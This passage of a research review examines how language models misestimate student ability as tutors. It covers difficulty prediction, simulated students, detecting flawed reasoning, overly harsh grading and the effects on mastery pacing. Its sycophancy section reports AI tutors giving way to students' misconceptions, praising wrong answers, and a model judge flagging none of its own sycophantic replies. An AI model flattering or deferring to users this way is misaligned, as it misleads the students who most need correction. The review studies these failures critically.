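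Differential item functioning, which testing organizations traditionally use to find questions that are unfairly hard for one demographic group, could make this comparison more precise. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses it to find questions on which people and chatbots differ systematically. If the curse of knowledge is at work, models should underestimate difficulty most on questions that are much easier for chatbots than for people. How a model solves a question may also be a better guide to its difficulty for people than whether the model gets it right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, use a model's written reasoning to predict how hard people will find a question.

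### Models that play a weaker student

The curse of knowledge is easier to see when a model has to answer as a student. Li and colleagues had each model retake the exams after telling it that it was a weak student. Scores typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, while GPT-4.1 rose from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading. The same instruction affected difficulty ratings more, leading GPT-5 to use more of the scale, although its ratings were still too low. GPT-5's rank correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 when its ratings without a role were averaged with those it gave as a weak, average and strong student. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to noise canceling out, not to successful imitation of students.

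*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to estimate the difficulty of 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US test given to a representative sample of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. For each question, a model answered as 300 students: 75 at the lowest of four skill levels, 105 at the next, 75 at the third and 45 at the top. The researchers compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did.

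They conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics usually simulate students better. The table shows how many questions each model could solve as itself, and the correlation between its simulated class and real students, averaged over the three grades.

| Model | Questions solved | Correlation with real students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.72 |
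| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 |

Google's Gemma models solved fewer questions than most of the others but simulated students best. Within the Gemma family, though, the model that solved the fewest questions was the worst simulator, and the one that solved the most was as good as any. The larger Llama also solved more questions and simulated students better than the smaller one. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B solved almost the same number of questions, yet their correlations were 0.72 and 0.43. The weaker models' advantage is therefore mostly Gemma's advantage over Llama and Qwen. Google's training may explain it, for example by making Gemma better at following instructions to play a role.

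The written answers suggest that a simulated student can make mistakes in its explanation and still choose the right answer. One question asked which expression does not equal two times five times eight. Llama 3.1 8B, playing a student at the lowest level, wrote that the product is 40, when it is 80. It then gave a reason for choosing "two times forty" but marked "ten times sixteen", which is correct. On another question, Gemma 2 9B multiplied 20 by 3, got 50, and after some confused reasoning chose a wrong option. A question comes out as hard only if simulated students make mistakes that lead them to wrong options.

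Even the good simulations were poor at predicting which mistakes students make. The most popular wrong option in the simulated class matched the most popular one among real students on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Guessing among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time, and some models did no better. Acquaye and colleagues use a chance rate of 25%, which counts the correct option as a possible guess.

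A model asked to imitate a chess player can fail by playing too well or by making mistakes that people don't, so poor imitation doesn't always mean that the model is too good at the subject. Yang and colleagues, whose simulated mathematics students appeared in the previous section, also asked GPT-5.4 to choose the moves that particular chess players would make. It matched 23% of their moves, compared with 45% for a specialized program trained on human games and 51% for simulators trained on players' records.

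Acquaye and colleagues also asked the models directly what percentage of students in a grade would answer each question correctly. The correlations with the real percentages were close to zero for all eleven models, including GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' study, where Qwen2.5 32B had a rank correlation of 0.56 on SAT mathematics, compared with −0.07 to 0.14 here. In that study, the model saw the correct answer, analyzed the question step by step and chose between easy, medium and hard. It is unclear whether those differences explain such a large gap, so the failure of direct questions may be specific to this prompt.

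### Fractions that models rate as easy

Newer models make a more specific mistake. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The "Easy Trap"*, gave 32 basic arithmetic questions to 770 second-year university students in Indonesia. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot, all from late 2025, rate each question five times on a scale from 1 to 100. The models put the questions in a reasonable order overall, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 with the share of students who got each question wrong. But they greatly underrated several of the eleven questions on fractions. These were the five worst cases:

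| Question | Students who were right | Average difficulty rating (1–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 34% | 12 |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38% | 13 |
| 2⅗ + 1⅔ | 43% | 17 |
| ⅔ − ⅗ | 45% | 15 |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 55% | 13 |

A rating of 12 seems too low because the models gave higher ratings to other questions that students found similarly hard. It doesn't mean that the models expected 88% of students to succeed, because the scale wasn't tied to percentages.

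The students' errors followed patterns. Many answered 50 to the first question, as if dividing by a half were the same as halving. In the second, both fractions are close to 1, so their sum is close to 2, but common answers were 19 and 21, the sums of the numerators and denominators respectively. La Hadi and colleagues argue that the models judge difficulty by what the curriculum expects. In their view, the models treat the questions as easy for university students because fractions are taught early and the procedures are short, although many students never lost their misconceptions.

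This explanation fits the results better than the curse of knowledge does. All four systems could almost certainly solve all 32 questions, so their ability to solve them can't explain why they underrated the difficulty of fractions in particular. The error also resembles the one Nathan and Koedinger found, in which teachers who follow the order of the textbook expect early topics to be easy. Models trained on textbooks and teachers' writing may have learned this expectation directly. However, La Hadi and colleagues did not test the explanation, for example by telling the models how often university students make mistakes with fractions. Eleven questions from one test are also a small sample.

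### The right order at the wrong level

A rank correlation, like AUC, doesn't change when every prediction rises by the same amount. A model can therefore rank questions perfectly by difficulty and still predict that far too many students will answer them correctly. A tutor could safely use such a model to choose the easiest question, but not to decide whether a class is ready to move on.

For the same reason, the correlations in the simulated classrooms don't show whether the simulated students did too well, and the correlation of 0.63 for teachers doesn't show whether teachers overestimate their students.

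FoundationalASSIST shows that a model can judge which of two problems is harder better than chance and still greatly overestimate students. Worden and colleagues gave 10,000 pairs of problems to the four models that had predicted students' answers and asked them which problem in each pair was harder. The models chose correctly 63.7% to 68.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, with 80% on pairs that differed greatly in difficulty and 57% on pairs that were close. Llama-3.3-70B came second at 65.7%, yet its predictions for individual students were far too optimistic and barely better than guessing. It hardly used its information about difficulty to predict who would fail.

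Llama also did fairly well at naming common mistakes. The models had to name the wrong option that students chose most often on each of 236 multiple-choice questions. Llama was right on 43.6%, compared with 35.8% for guessing and 47.9% for Qwen Instruct, the best of the four. So although Llama was the most optimistic about students, it did not have the least information about their errors. This skill matters for teaching, since students in research cited by Worden and colleagues improved more on questions where their teacher could name the most common wrong answer.

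All four models did worse than chance on a third task, choosing which of two problems better separates strong students from weak ones. They were right on 31% to 47% of pairs. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models usually chose the harder problem. A problem that almost everyone gets wrong reveals little about who is struggling, so a tutor that chose its test questions this way could get less information about its students than one that chose them at random.

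### Explanations that don't depend on the answer

Models made some of their largest overestimates when they had no question to solve. Llama 3 8B greatly overestimated students without seeing the text of any question. GPT-4.1 overestimated chemistry students by 33 points when it saw only their last words, and by 47 points when it also saw the problem and other context. Even if knowing the solution caused the whole 14-point increase, it would explain only about 30% of the 47-point overestimate.

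These results are easier to explain if the model has a default guess about how often students succeed, a possibility raised in the previous section. Such a guess would also explain how Llama-3.3-70B could compare problems reasonably well and still almost always predict success. If the model starts from a high expected success rate and lowers it only a little for a hard problem, nearly all its predictions stay above the cutoff for "correct".

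Differences between models also suggest that knowing the answer is not the main cause of optimism. If it were, the strongest problem solvers should be the most optimistic. But among the models whose break-even rates appear in the previous section, the small and fairly weak Llama 3 8B, WizardLM-2 and Qwen2.5-7B all had higher rates than GPT-4.1. These figures come from different tests and prompts, so they can't rule out a smaller effect of knowledge, though they do make it unlikely that optimism simply grows with ability.

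A default guess applies the same number to every question, so it can't explain why models underestimate the difficulty of fractions more than that of other arithmetic that students find equally hard. That requires some learned assumption about fractions, plausibly from the order of topics in the curriculum. Both explanations can be true, with the default guess setting the general level of the estimates and assumptions about topics determining which questions the model misjudges most.

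Models may also expect people to behave more sensibly than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using a large collection of human choices between gambles, such as a certain small payment or a chance of a bigger one. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than they did. People make a similar assumption about each other. When asked what someone's choices revealed about their preferences, the models reached conclusions that were highly correlated with those of human participants.

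Applied to students, this would make a model expect too few careless mistakes and too much learning from feedback, though it wouldn't necessarily make the model expect correct answers. A student who consistently applies the belief that dividing always makes a number smaller will get 100 ÷ ½ wrong every time. A model that assumed only consistency would predict that error after seeing the student make it, whereas a model that substituted its own knowledge for the student's would predict 200. In FoundationalASSIST, the models had long records of each student's mistakes but rarely predicted the exact wrong answer, which fits the second description better. This is weak evidence, because many of those errors may have been slips or involved a misconception that the record didn't reveal.

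Later work suggests that models can learn to predict less rational behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuned model predicted new participants' choices better than the original, and in nearly all of the experiments it also beat models that psychologists had designed for the purpose. As with Llama 3 8B and the ASSISTments records, training on what people did improved the model's predictions without reducing its knowledge of the right answer.

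## Judging whether a student has understood

A tutor also has to judge work a student has already done. An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but the tutor has to read the explanation or the steps to tell whether the student understood. Overestimating a student here means accepting flawed reasoning as sound. Language models often do this, but they also reject a good deal of sound reasoning, and some recent models find more fault with students' work than human graders do.

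### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Suppose a student solves (−8) − (−5) by writing that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer is −3. The answer is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is actually 3. A tutor that checks only answers would confirm the student's false rule. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) calls this failure the correct answer trap.

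They used 20,964 answers that students gave to 15 mathematics questions on Eedi, each with a short written explanation. Expert raters had judged 60% of the answers right and soundly reasoned, and 38% wrong because of a misconception. Another 343 answers (1.6%) were right but rested on flawed reasoning, and the researchers kept 61 of these for testing. They fine-tuned two small models, T5-small and BERT-base, on a separate part of the data. They gave only instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, and two older Llama models.

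| Model | Flawed reasoning caught | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, fine-tuned | 57% | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 54% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% |

Both columns cover only right answers. The Llama models caught about as many flawed explanations as Gemini, but largely because they flagged so many explanations overall. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost half of the sound ones.

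A program that ignored the explanations, passing every right answer and flagging every wrong one, would agree with the raters on 98.4% of the data, so the small models could match most of the ratings without learning to use the explanations. Imran and Bulathwela looked for this shortcut with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of the input contributed to a model's output. The student's answer contributed more than the explanation when a small model missed flawed reasoning, and less when it caught the flaw.

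Gemini was also less likely to find a mistake in work that ended in a right answer. The researchers gave it 400 competition mathematics solutions written by other models. People had checked the solutions for errors, and all 400 contained a mistake in the reasoning. Gemini found the mistake in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer but in only 83% of those with a right one. The solutions were not students' work, but because all of them were flawed, the comparison isolates the effect of a right answer better than the Eedi data does.

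The 84% comes from a prompt that told the model to watch for right answers with bad reasoning. With a more general prompt from earlier research, the figure on the same 61 answers was 59%. A tutor whose instructions don't mention such answers might therefore miss about two in five of them.

Two of the 15 questions, (−8) − (−5) and solving A/10 = 9/15 for A, accounted for 71% of the flawed right answers. In both, a common mistake happens to lead to the right number. No common mistake does so for 2y = 24, which produced almost no flawed right answers. Some of the labels are debatable. Imran and Bulathwela count students who cross-multiply mechanically among those who reach A = 6 without understanding proportions, but cross-multiplying is a valid method, and a short explanation may not show whether the student knows why it works.

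### Why most flags are false alarms

Flawed right answers are so rare that even a small error rate on the other answers produces more false alarms than catches. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right but badly reasoned, $d$ the share of these that a model catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{false alarms per catch} = \frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi} = \frac{0.06 \times 0.984}{0.836 \times 0.0164} \approx 4.3$$

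Imran and Bulathwela report this figure for Gemini. It is somewhat too high for a tutor with an answer key, because it applies the 6% rate to wrong answers too, and flagging a wrong answer is not a false alarm. Of 1,000 right answers, about 973 would be soundly reasoned and 27 would not. Gemini would wrongly flag 58 of the 973 and correctly flag 22 of the 27, or 2.6 false alarms for each correct flag.

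Better detection would hardly help, because even if Gemini caught all 27, there would still be more than two false alarms for each one caught. To get down to one false alarm per catch, Gemini would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of sound explanations instead of 6%.

On the same numbers, Gemini would accept about 919 of the 1,000 explanations as sound, when 973 are. On average, it therefore underestimates these students by about five points, even though it misses one flawed explanation in six.

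### Letting the model ask for clarification

*The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a follow-up, replaced the yes-or-no judgment with four grades: clear reasoning, needs clarification, misconception detected, and wrong answer. The prompt also included a mark scheme describing the expected reasoning. Of the 3,702 answers in the test set, 2,221 were right and soundly reasoned, and 61, the same number as before, were right but had flawed reasoning.

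| Model | Flawed: detected | Flawed: sent for clarification | Flawed: missed | Sound: wrongly flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 35 | – | 26 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 11 | 7 | 198 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | 7 | 3 | 400 | 7.8 |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. BERT did not have the option of grading an answer as needing clarification. Gemma 4, an open model that Google released in 2026, missed only three flawed explanations but wrongly attributed misconceptions to 18% of the students who had reasoned soundly. Gemini also marked roughly 17% of the sound explanations as needing clarification, so about a quarter of these students would have had to explain themselves again or been told they had a misconception when they did not.

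Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a classifier alone is not viable "at any foreseeable accuracy". BERT's results don't support such a strong claim, since about seven in ten of its flags were right, but it did miss 26 of the 61. It had also probably trained on other students' answers to the same 15 questions, so it might do much worse on a new question.

The explanations that Gemma sent for clarification seem to be hard for people to judge too. For most of the seven flawed ones, the human raters had not been able to name a specific misconception either. The mark scheme mainly helped Gemma avoid wrongly flagging sound explanations. Without it, Gemma caught just as many flawed explanations, but the share of sound ones it flagged rose from 18% to 25%.

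### Wrong steps and valid detours

*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) tested whether four models from 2024 could recognize errors in individual steps, as a tutor must do to catch them before the student reaches a final answer. The problems came from three collections of existing tutoring software, which also supplied the correct steps. Some of the wrong steps came from students, but a language model wrote many of them. Each model recognized fewer than half of the wrong steps in every collection. In one collection, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 92% of the correct steps and 89% of the wrong ones. In another, GPT-4o accepted only 28% of the correct steps and 57% of the wrong ones, so the models did not always tend toward acceptance.

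*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of correct step in a logic proof. An optimal step brings the proof closer to its conclusion along an expert's path, while a valid alternative follows the rules but doesn't shorten the proof. The researchers took 516 partly finished proofs from a university logic tutor and listed every step that the rules of logic allowed at each point. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 then produced next steps and judged them, each under three conditions that gave different amounts of information about the expert's solution. This yielded 10,836 pairs of steps and feedback.

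The models identified optimal steps with F1 scores of 94% to 99%. But the prompt contained the expert's next step, so a model could recognize an optimal step by comparing the student's step with the expert's. The models did much worse on steps that differed from the expert's, where they had to check the logic.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Valid alternatives rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
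|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% | 14 points |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 26% | 19 points |
| o3 | 30% | 41% | 30 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% | 33 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 55% | 17 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6% | 91% | 2 points |

The last column is the share of wrong steps a model rejected minus the share of valid alternatives it rejected, so a perfect judge would score 100 and a coin toss 0. The models that accepted the most wrong steps rejected the fewest valid alternatives, and vice versa. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B were equally bad at distinguishing wrong steps from valid alternatives, but Gemini usually accepted a step that differed from the expert's, while Qwen more often rejected it. Such models differ mostly in whether they accept or reject by default, much as models that predict answers differ in their default guess. Giving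 the models the rule and the earlier statements behind the expert's step, as well as the step itself, made almost no difference.

The study probably exaggerates how readily the models would accept a real student's errors. The tutor's logs did not record students' reasoning, so the study instead asked the models for the best next step. Each model apparently judged only its own steps, since 516 proofs, seven models and three conditions give exactly 10,836 pairs. A wrong step was therefore the model's own best attempt, and a model that misunderstands a rule is likely to misapply it again when checking. Llama's figures are also based on fewer than 50 cases.

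### Graders that find too much fault

Newer models have tended to be pessimistic when diagnosing real students. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) took 100 moments from online mathematics lessons in which a student had gone wrong or left a task unfinished. Two researchers classified each moment by cause, such as a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out a correct method, or the student's uncertainty. They could also decide that the transcript contained too little evidence to tell. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then classified the same moments with the same instructions and 17 worked examples.

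All three models diagnosed conceptual gaps too often. When the researchers saw a slip, the models diagnosed a conceptual gap 61% of the time, but there were only six slips. The result for missing evidence is firmer. The researchers withheld a diagnosis in 21 cases, while each model did so in only 9 or 10. In one of these cases, the recording cut off a student in the middle of a division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutor that acted on such diagnoses would reteach ideas that students already understood.

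The models agreed with each other much more than with the researchers, so a majority vote among them would not remove the error. But the researchers had agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. The sample also contained no students who were doing well, so the finding that models name too serious a cause is limited to cases where something has already gone wrong. Whether models would notice a conceptual gap behind a correct answer remains untested here.

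Open models have also graded more harshly than teaching assistants. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six of them with three assistants on 92 exam diagrams in UML, a standard notation for drawing how the parts of a program relate. The rubric had 40 criteria worth up to a point each. Qwen3-80B lowered 5.6 marks for every one it raised, and its grades averaged about 3.5 points below the assistants'. GLM 4.7, the most accurate of the six, was about 1.8 points below, and Gemma 3 27B was nearly neutral. Some of this harshness may come from oversight, since a grader that misses something in a student's work gives no credit for it. The models did worst on a part of the diagram described only near the end of the exam text.

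Instructions can greatly change how severely a model grades. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2026 on grading 28 university exams. The original prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models sometimes deducted too much. A prompt that gave more credit for partly correct ideas brought all six closer to the human marks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the average error in the total score fell from 16.3 to 11.1 points. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) found a much larger effect on a computer vision exam marked out of 35. A short instruction to be a strict grader left 14 of 17 open models at least 8 points from the human marks on average. The best configuration was off by 1.6 points, less than the 2.6-point difference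 between two human graders.

Follow-up questions can reveal what a student understands, but a model that grades during a conversation can be lenient in another way, by crediting the student with ideas that came from the interviewer. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) used GPT-5.2 to build a written version of an oral exam, with one copy of the model interviewing the student and another grading the answers. Before using it in a class of 11, they tested it on 11 simulated students, who discussed an invented scientific procedure so that the model playing a weak student could not know too much. All 11 received the intended grade. After reviewing transcripts from the real students, however, they concluded that the grading had to be improved to credit only ideas that came from the student. They then added a simulated student who shows knowledge only under specific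 questioning and therefore should not receive the top grade.

### When the student pushes back

Students also influence a tutor's verdict by stating what they believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess such as "Is it C?" A correct guess made the models more accurate and a wrong guess made them less accurate, by up to 15 points each way for GPT-4.1-nano. On 6% of questions, GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned, compared with 4% for the older GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.1-nano.

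This pattern looks like optimism in its effects, because the model becomes better at confirming right answers and worse at catching wrong ones, which harms the students who most need correction. But the models were answering the questions themselves, so the experiment shows that a student can change a model's answer, not its assessment of the student.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested something closer to a tutoring conversation in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. A simulated student stated a misconception, received a reply from GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then pressed the model to agree in one of three ways. The model then endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 replies.

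| What the student did | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Defended the error with advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

How confidently the student spoke made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude was most easily misled by jargon when the student sounded unsure. The rates cover only the reply after the pressure, so they may include misconceptions the tutor had already accepted in its first reply. None of these students simply claimed to understand, which may be what real students most often tell a tutor.

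The true rate could be higher than 14%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as judges of the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given way in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in 10. If that share held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. Such counts depend heavily on the judge. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 exchanges as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40.

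An agreeable tutor can also underestimate students. A Princeton thesis, *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), tested eleven models on school mathematics and asked them to evaluate students' reasoning as well as answers. When a student cited an authority, models often abandoned a correct answer for the student's wrong one. But when evaluating reasoning, they were most easily misled by students who doubted their own correct work, and diagnosed misconceptions those students did not have. An agreeable tutor therefore tends to adopt students' opinions of their own work, overrating those who are confident but wrong and underrating those who are right but hesitant.

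Praise can mislead a student even when the tutor has noticed the error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback on statistics exams that began with "Good work" although the answer was not correct. The logic tutors in the study by Yasir and colleagues also congratulated students on invalid steps, but they had been instructed to acknowledge correct reasoning before addressing errors, which may have encouraged this. False approval is particularly harmful because students have trouble noticing it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research in which students had more trouble detecting feedback that called a wrong answer right than detecting other feedback errors.

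### One bias or several

Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested in three of the studies, provides the clearest evidence that models are not uniformly optimistic about students. It overestimated the success rate of ASSISTments students by about 25 points, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of the sound explanations from Eedi and rejected 91% of the valid alternatives in logic. Even without the logic figure, which is shaky, these results show that a model can overestimate a student's chance of answering the next question correctly and still find fault too often with the student's reasoning.

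The wording of the task probably explains part of this reversal. Asking a model whether a student will succeed invites a guess about students in general, while asking it to identify a misconception suggests that there is one to find. When a rubric requires explicit evidence, the student gets no credit by default if the model overlooks something. This explanation remains a conjecture because no study has asked one model all these questions about the same students, but the large effects of strict and lenient grading instructions support it.

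The other errors have different causes. Gemini 3 Flash scrutinized reasoning less closely when the final answer was right, which is a real bias toward leniency. Deference to the student can make a model too lenient or too harsh, depending on what the student believes. Across the studies, models had a limited ability to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, so their verdicts could depend on defaults, final answers and students' opinions instead.

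A developer therefore can't measure a model's optimism on one task and apply the same correction to every other. Subtracting 25 points from Llama's average prediction would bring it close to the ASSISTments students' real success rate. But the same model already rejects a third of students' sound explanations, and making it stricter would only lead it to reject more of them.

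## What an inflated estimate does to a tutor that paces by mastery

A tutor has to turn its estimate into a decision, and some decisions tolerate error better than others. Consider the choice between moving a student on and setting more practice. Moving on has a cost $c$ if the student isn't ready, and more practice has a cost $o$ if the student is. With $p$ for the chance that the student is ready, the expected cost of moving on is $(1-p)c$ and the expected cost of more practice is $po$. Moving on is therefore cheaper when

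$$p > \frac{c}{c+o}$$

Suppose premature advancement is four times as harmful as needless practice. The threshold is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. The usual mastery threshold of 0.95 corresponds to treating premature advancement as 19 times as harmful.

GPT-4.1 overestimated the chemistry students by 0.325 when it gave probabilities from the short prompt. If every estimate is inflated by that much, the tutor will advance students whose true chance of being ready is as low as 0.475. For a student at that level, advancing has an expected loss of 0.525 × 4 = 2.1, compared with 0.475 for more practice. The designers wanted to treat premature advancement as four times as bad as needless practice, but the tutor's decisions now fit a ratio of about 0.9 to 1.

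The example is simplified, because the 0.325 describes predictions of the next answer, not of readiness, and a real model doesn't add the same amount to every estimate. A constant shift would keep the students in the right order, but GPT-4.1's predictions barely separated the steps that would succeed from those that would fail, so a tutor using it would also hold back some students who were ready.

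### Harder problems and fewer hints

The same shift affects which problems the tutor chooses. Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, cite research from the 1970s in which students took less part in computer-based lessons when their expected accuracy fell below 80%. If a tutor therefore looks for problems that a student has an 80% chance of solving, but its estimates are 32.5 percentage points too high, it will pick problems that the student has a 47.5% chance of solving.

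Other tutors choose the problem with the most unmastered skills. An inflated estimate makes the tutor stop counting a skill as unmastered too early. The student then practices that skill only when it happens to appear in a problem chosen for other skills.

The error compounds when a tutor withdraws hints from a problem with several steps. Suppose the tutor stops offering a hint before a step once it estimates that the student has a 0.80 chance of getting the step right. If the steps are independent, a student who really has that chance will complete five such steps without a mistake about 33% of the time, compared with about 2% for a student whose true chance is 0.475. Borchers and colleagues warn of both instruction that is too advanced and help that ends too soon. Help after a mistake can matter a good deal. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students learned more when an AI tutor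 guided them back to the right answer after each error.

### How costly premature advancement is

The 4 to 1 ratio is invented, and the evidence on how much moving on early harms students is mixed. Rori, the WhatsApp tutor, let students move on without mastery, so its records show how they did in the next lesson. Zhang and colleagues compared students' estimated mastery at the end of one lesson with their accuracy in the next. Students who finished below 0.30 got 53% of the next lesson's questions right, while those at 0.98 or above got 83%.

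Most of that 30-point gap probably reflects differences between students, because students who do well in one lesson tend to do well in the next. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for differences between students and between problems, the gap shrank to about 7 points. They point out that even this smaller gap may not be an effect of mastery, because the data are correlational.

Teachers sometimes move students on before they master a section. Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, studied 4,460 high school students who used Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program, during a randomized trial. In the first year, students mastered 85% of the sections they worked on. In another 13%, the software ran out of problems and moved them on without mastery. Teachers moved students out of about 1% of sections, and twice that share in the second year, sometimes to help them catch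 up with the class. Being moved on by a teacher appeared to lower students' scores on the final test, though the effect varied widely between classrooms and the trial did not randomize these decisions.

Other results from the trial suggest that mastery matters less than the theory implies. Students mastered only 81% of their sections in the second year, yet that was the year the program significantly raised test scores. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, also found that students who were more likely to master their sections didn't gain more from the program, and may have gained less. One possible reason is that they already knew much of the material.

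### A starting estimate that is too high

Whether an inflated estimate lasts depends on where it enters the calculation. Bayesian knowledge tracing begins with an estimate $L$ that the student has mastered the skill and revises it after each answer. With $G$ for the chance of a lucky guess and $S$ for the chance of a slip, the revised probability $P$ is

$$P_{\text{right}} = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G} \qquad P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)}$$

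The method then allows for the chance $T$ that the student learned the skill from this practice:

$$L_{\text{next}} = P + (1-P)\,T$$

Suppose $L$ starts at 0.30, with $T$ = 0.10, $G$ = 0.20 and $S$ = 0.10. After one right answer, $P$ is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which gives 0.69. The table compares this student's estimates with those of a student who gives the same answers but starts with an inflated estimate of 0.70.

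| Answers so far | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| right, right | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| right, right, right | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| wrong | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| wrong, right | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| wrong, right, right | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| wrong, right, right, right | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With the inflated start, the estimate passes 0.95 after two right answers instead of three. A student who lacks the skill and learns nothing has a 4% chance of guessing two answers in a row, compared with 0.8% for three. But a single wrong answer lowers the inflated estimate to 0.30. After that, the student needs three right answers in a row to pass, whichever estimate the tutor started with, so the inflation no longer affects when the student moves on.

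A randomized experiment has tested almost exactly this difference. ALEKS, a tutoring program used mainly for mathematics and chemistry, begins with an assessment that estimates the student's chance of answering each topic correctly. To pass a topic classified as unknown, a student normally needs a score of 5, which can be reached with three right answers in a row. A topic classified as uncertain needs only a score of 3, which can be reached with two. An inflated estimate that moved a topic from unknown to uncertain would therefore reduce the right answers needed in a row from three to two.

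In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues randomly assigned the two mastery thresholds to a tenth of the topics students started. Later, ALEKS gave students a randomly chosen question on a topic they had passed. The table shows the share who answered it correctly, grouped by what they first did when learning the topic.

| First action on the topic | Higher bar | Lower bar |
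|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 68% | 67% |
| Answered incorrectly | 58% | 55% |
| Opened the explanation | 56% | 53% |

The lower bar did little harm, and it cut the average time on a topic from 6.6 minutes to 5.1. Students who struggled at first lost more than the others, though the difference shrank over the following weeks. Part of that difference may reflect which students passed, since the lower bar let slightly more through. This is good evidence that a tutor can tolerate a starting estimate that is somewhat too high, provided it still requires right answers and marks them accurately.

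### A bias that returns after every answer

A language model that re-estimates the student's mastery at every turn can repeat the error each time. Suppose the correct estimates are those in the column that starts at 0.30, and the model always adds 0.325. Its estimate will pass 0.95 once the correct one passes 0.625, which takes one right answer. A student without the skill has a 20% chance of guessing that answer, compared with a 4% chance of guessing the two answers needed when only the starting estimate is inflated. A wrong answer still lowers the model's estimate, but the new estimate will also be 0.325 too high. More evidence from the session may not remove this bias, since GPT-4.1's predictions for the chemistry students were more optimistic with the longer prompt.

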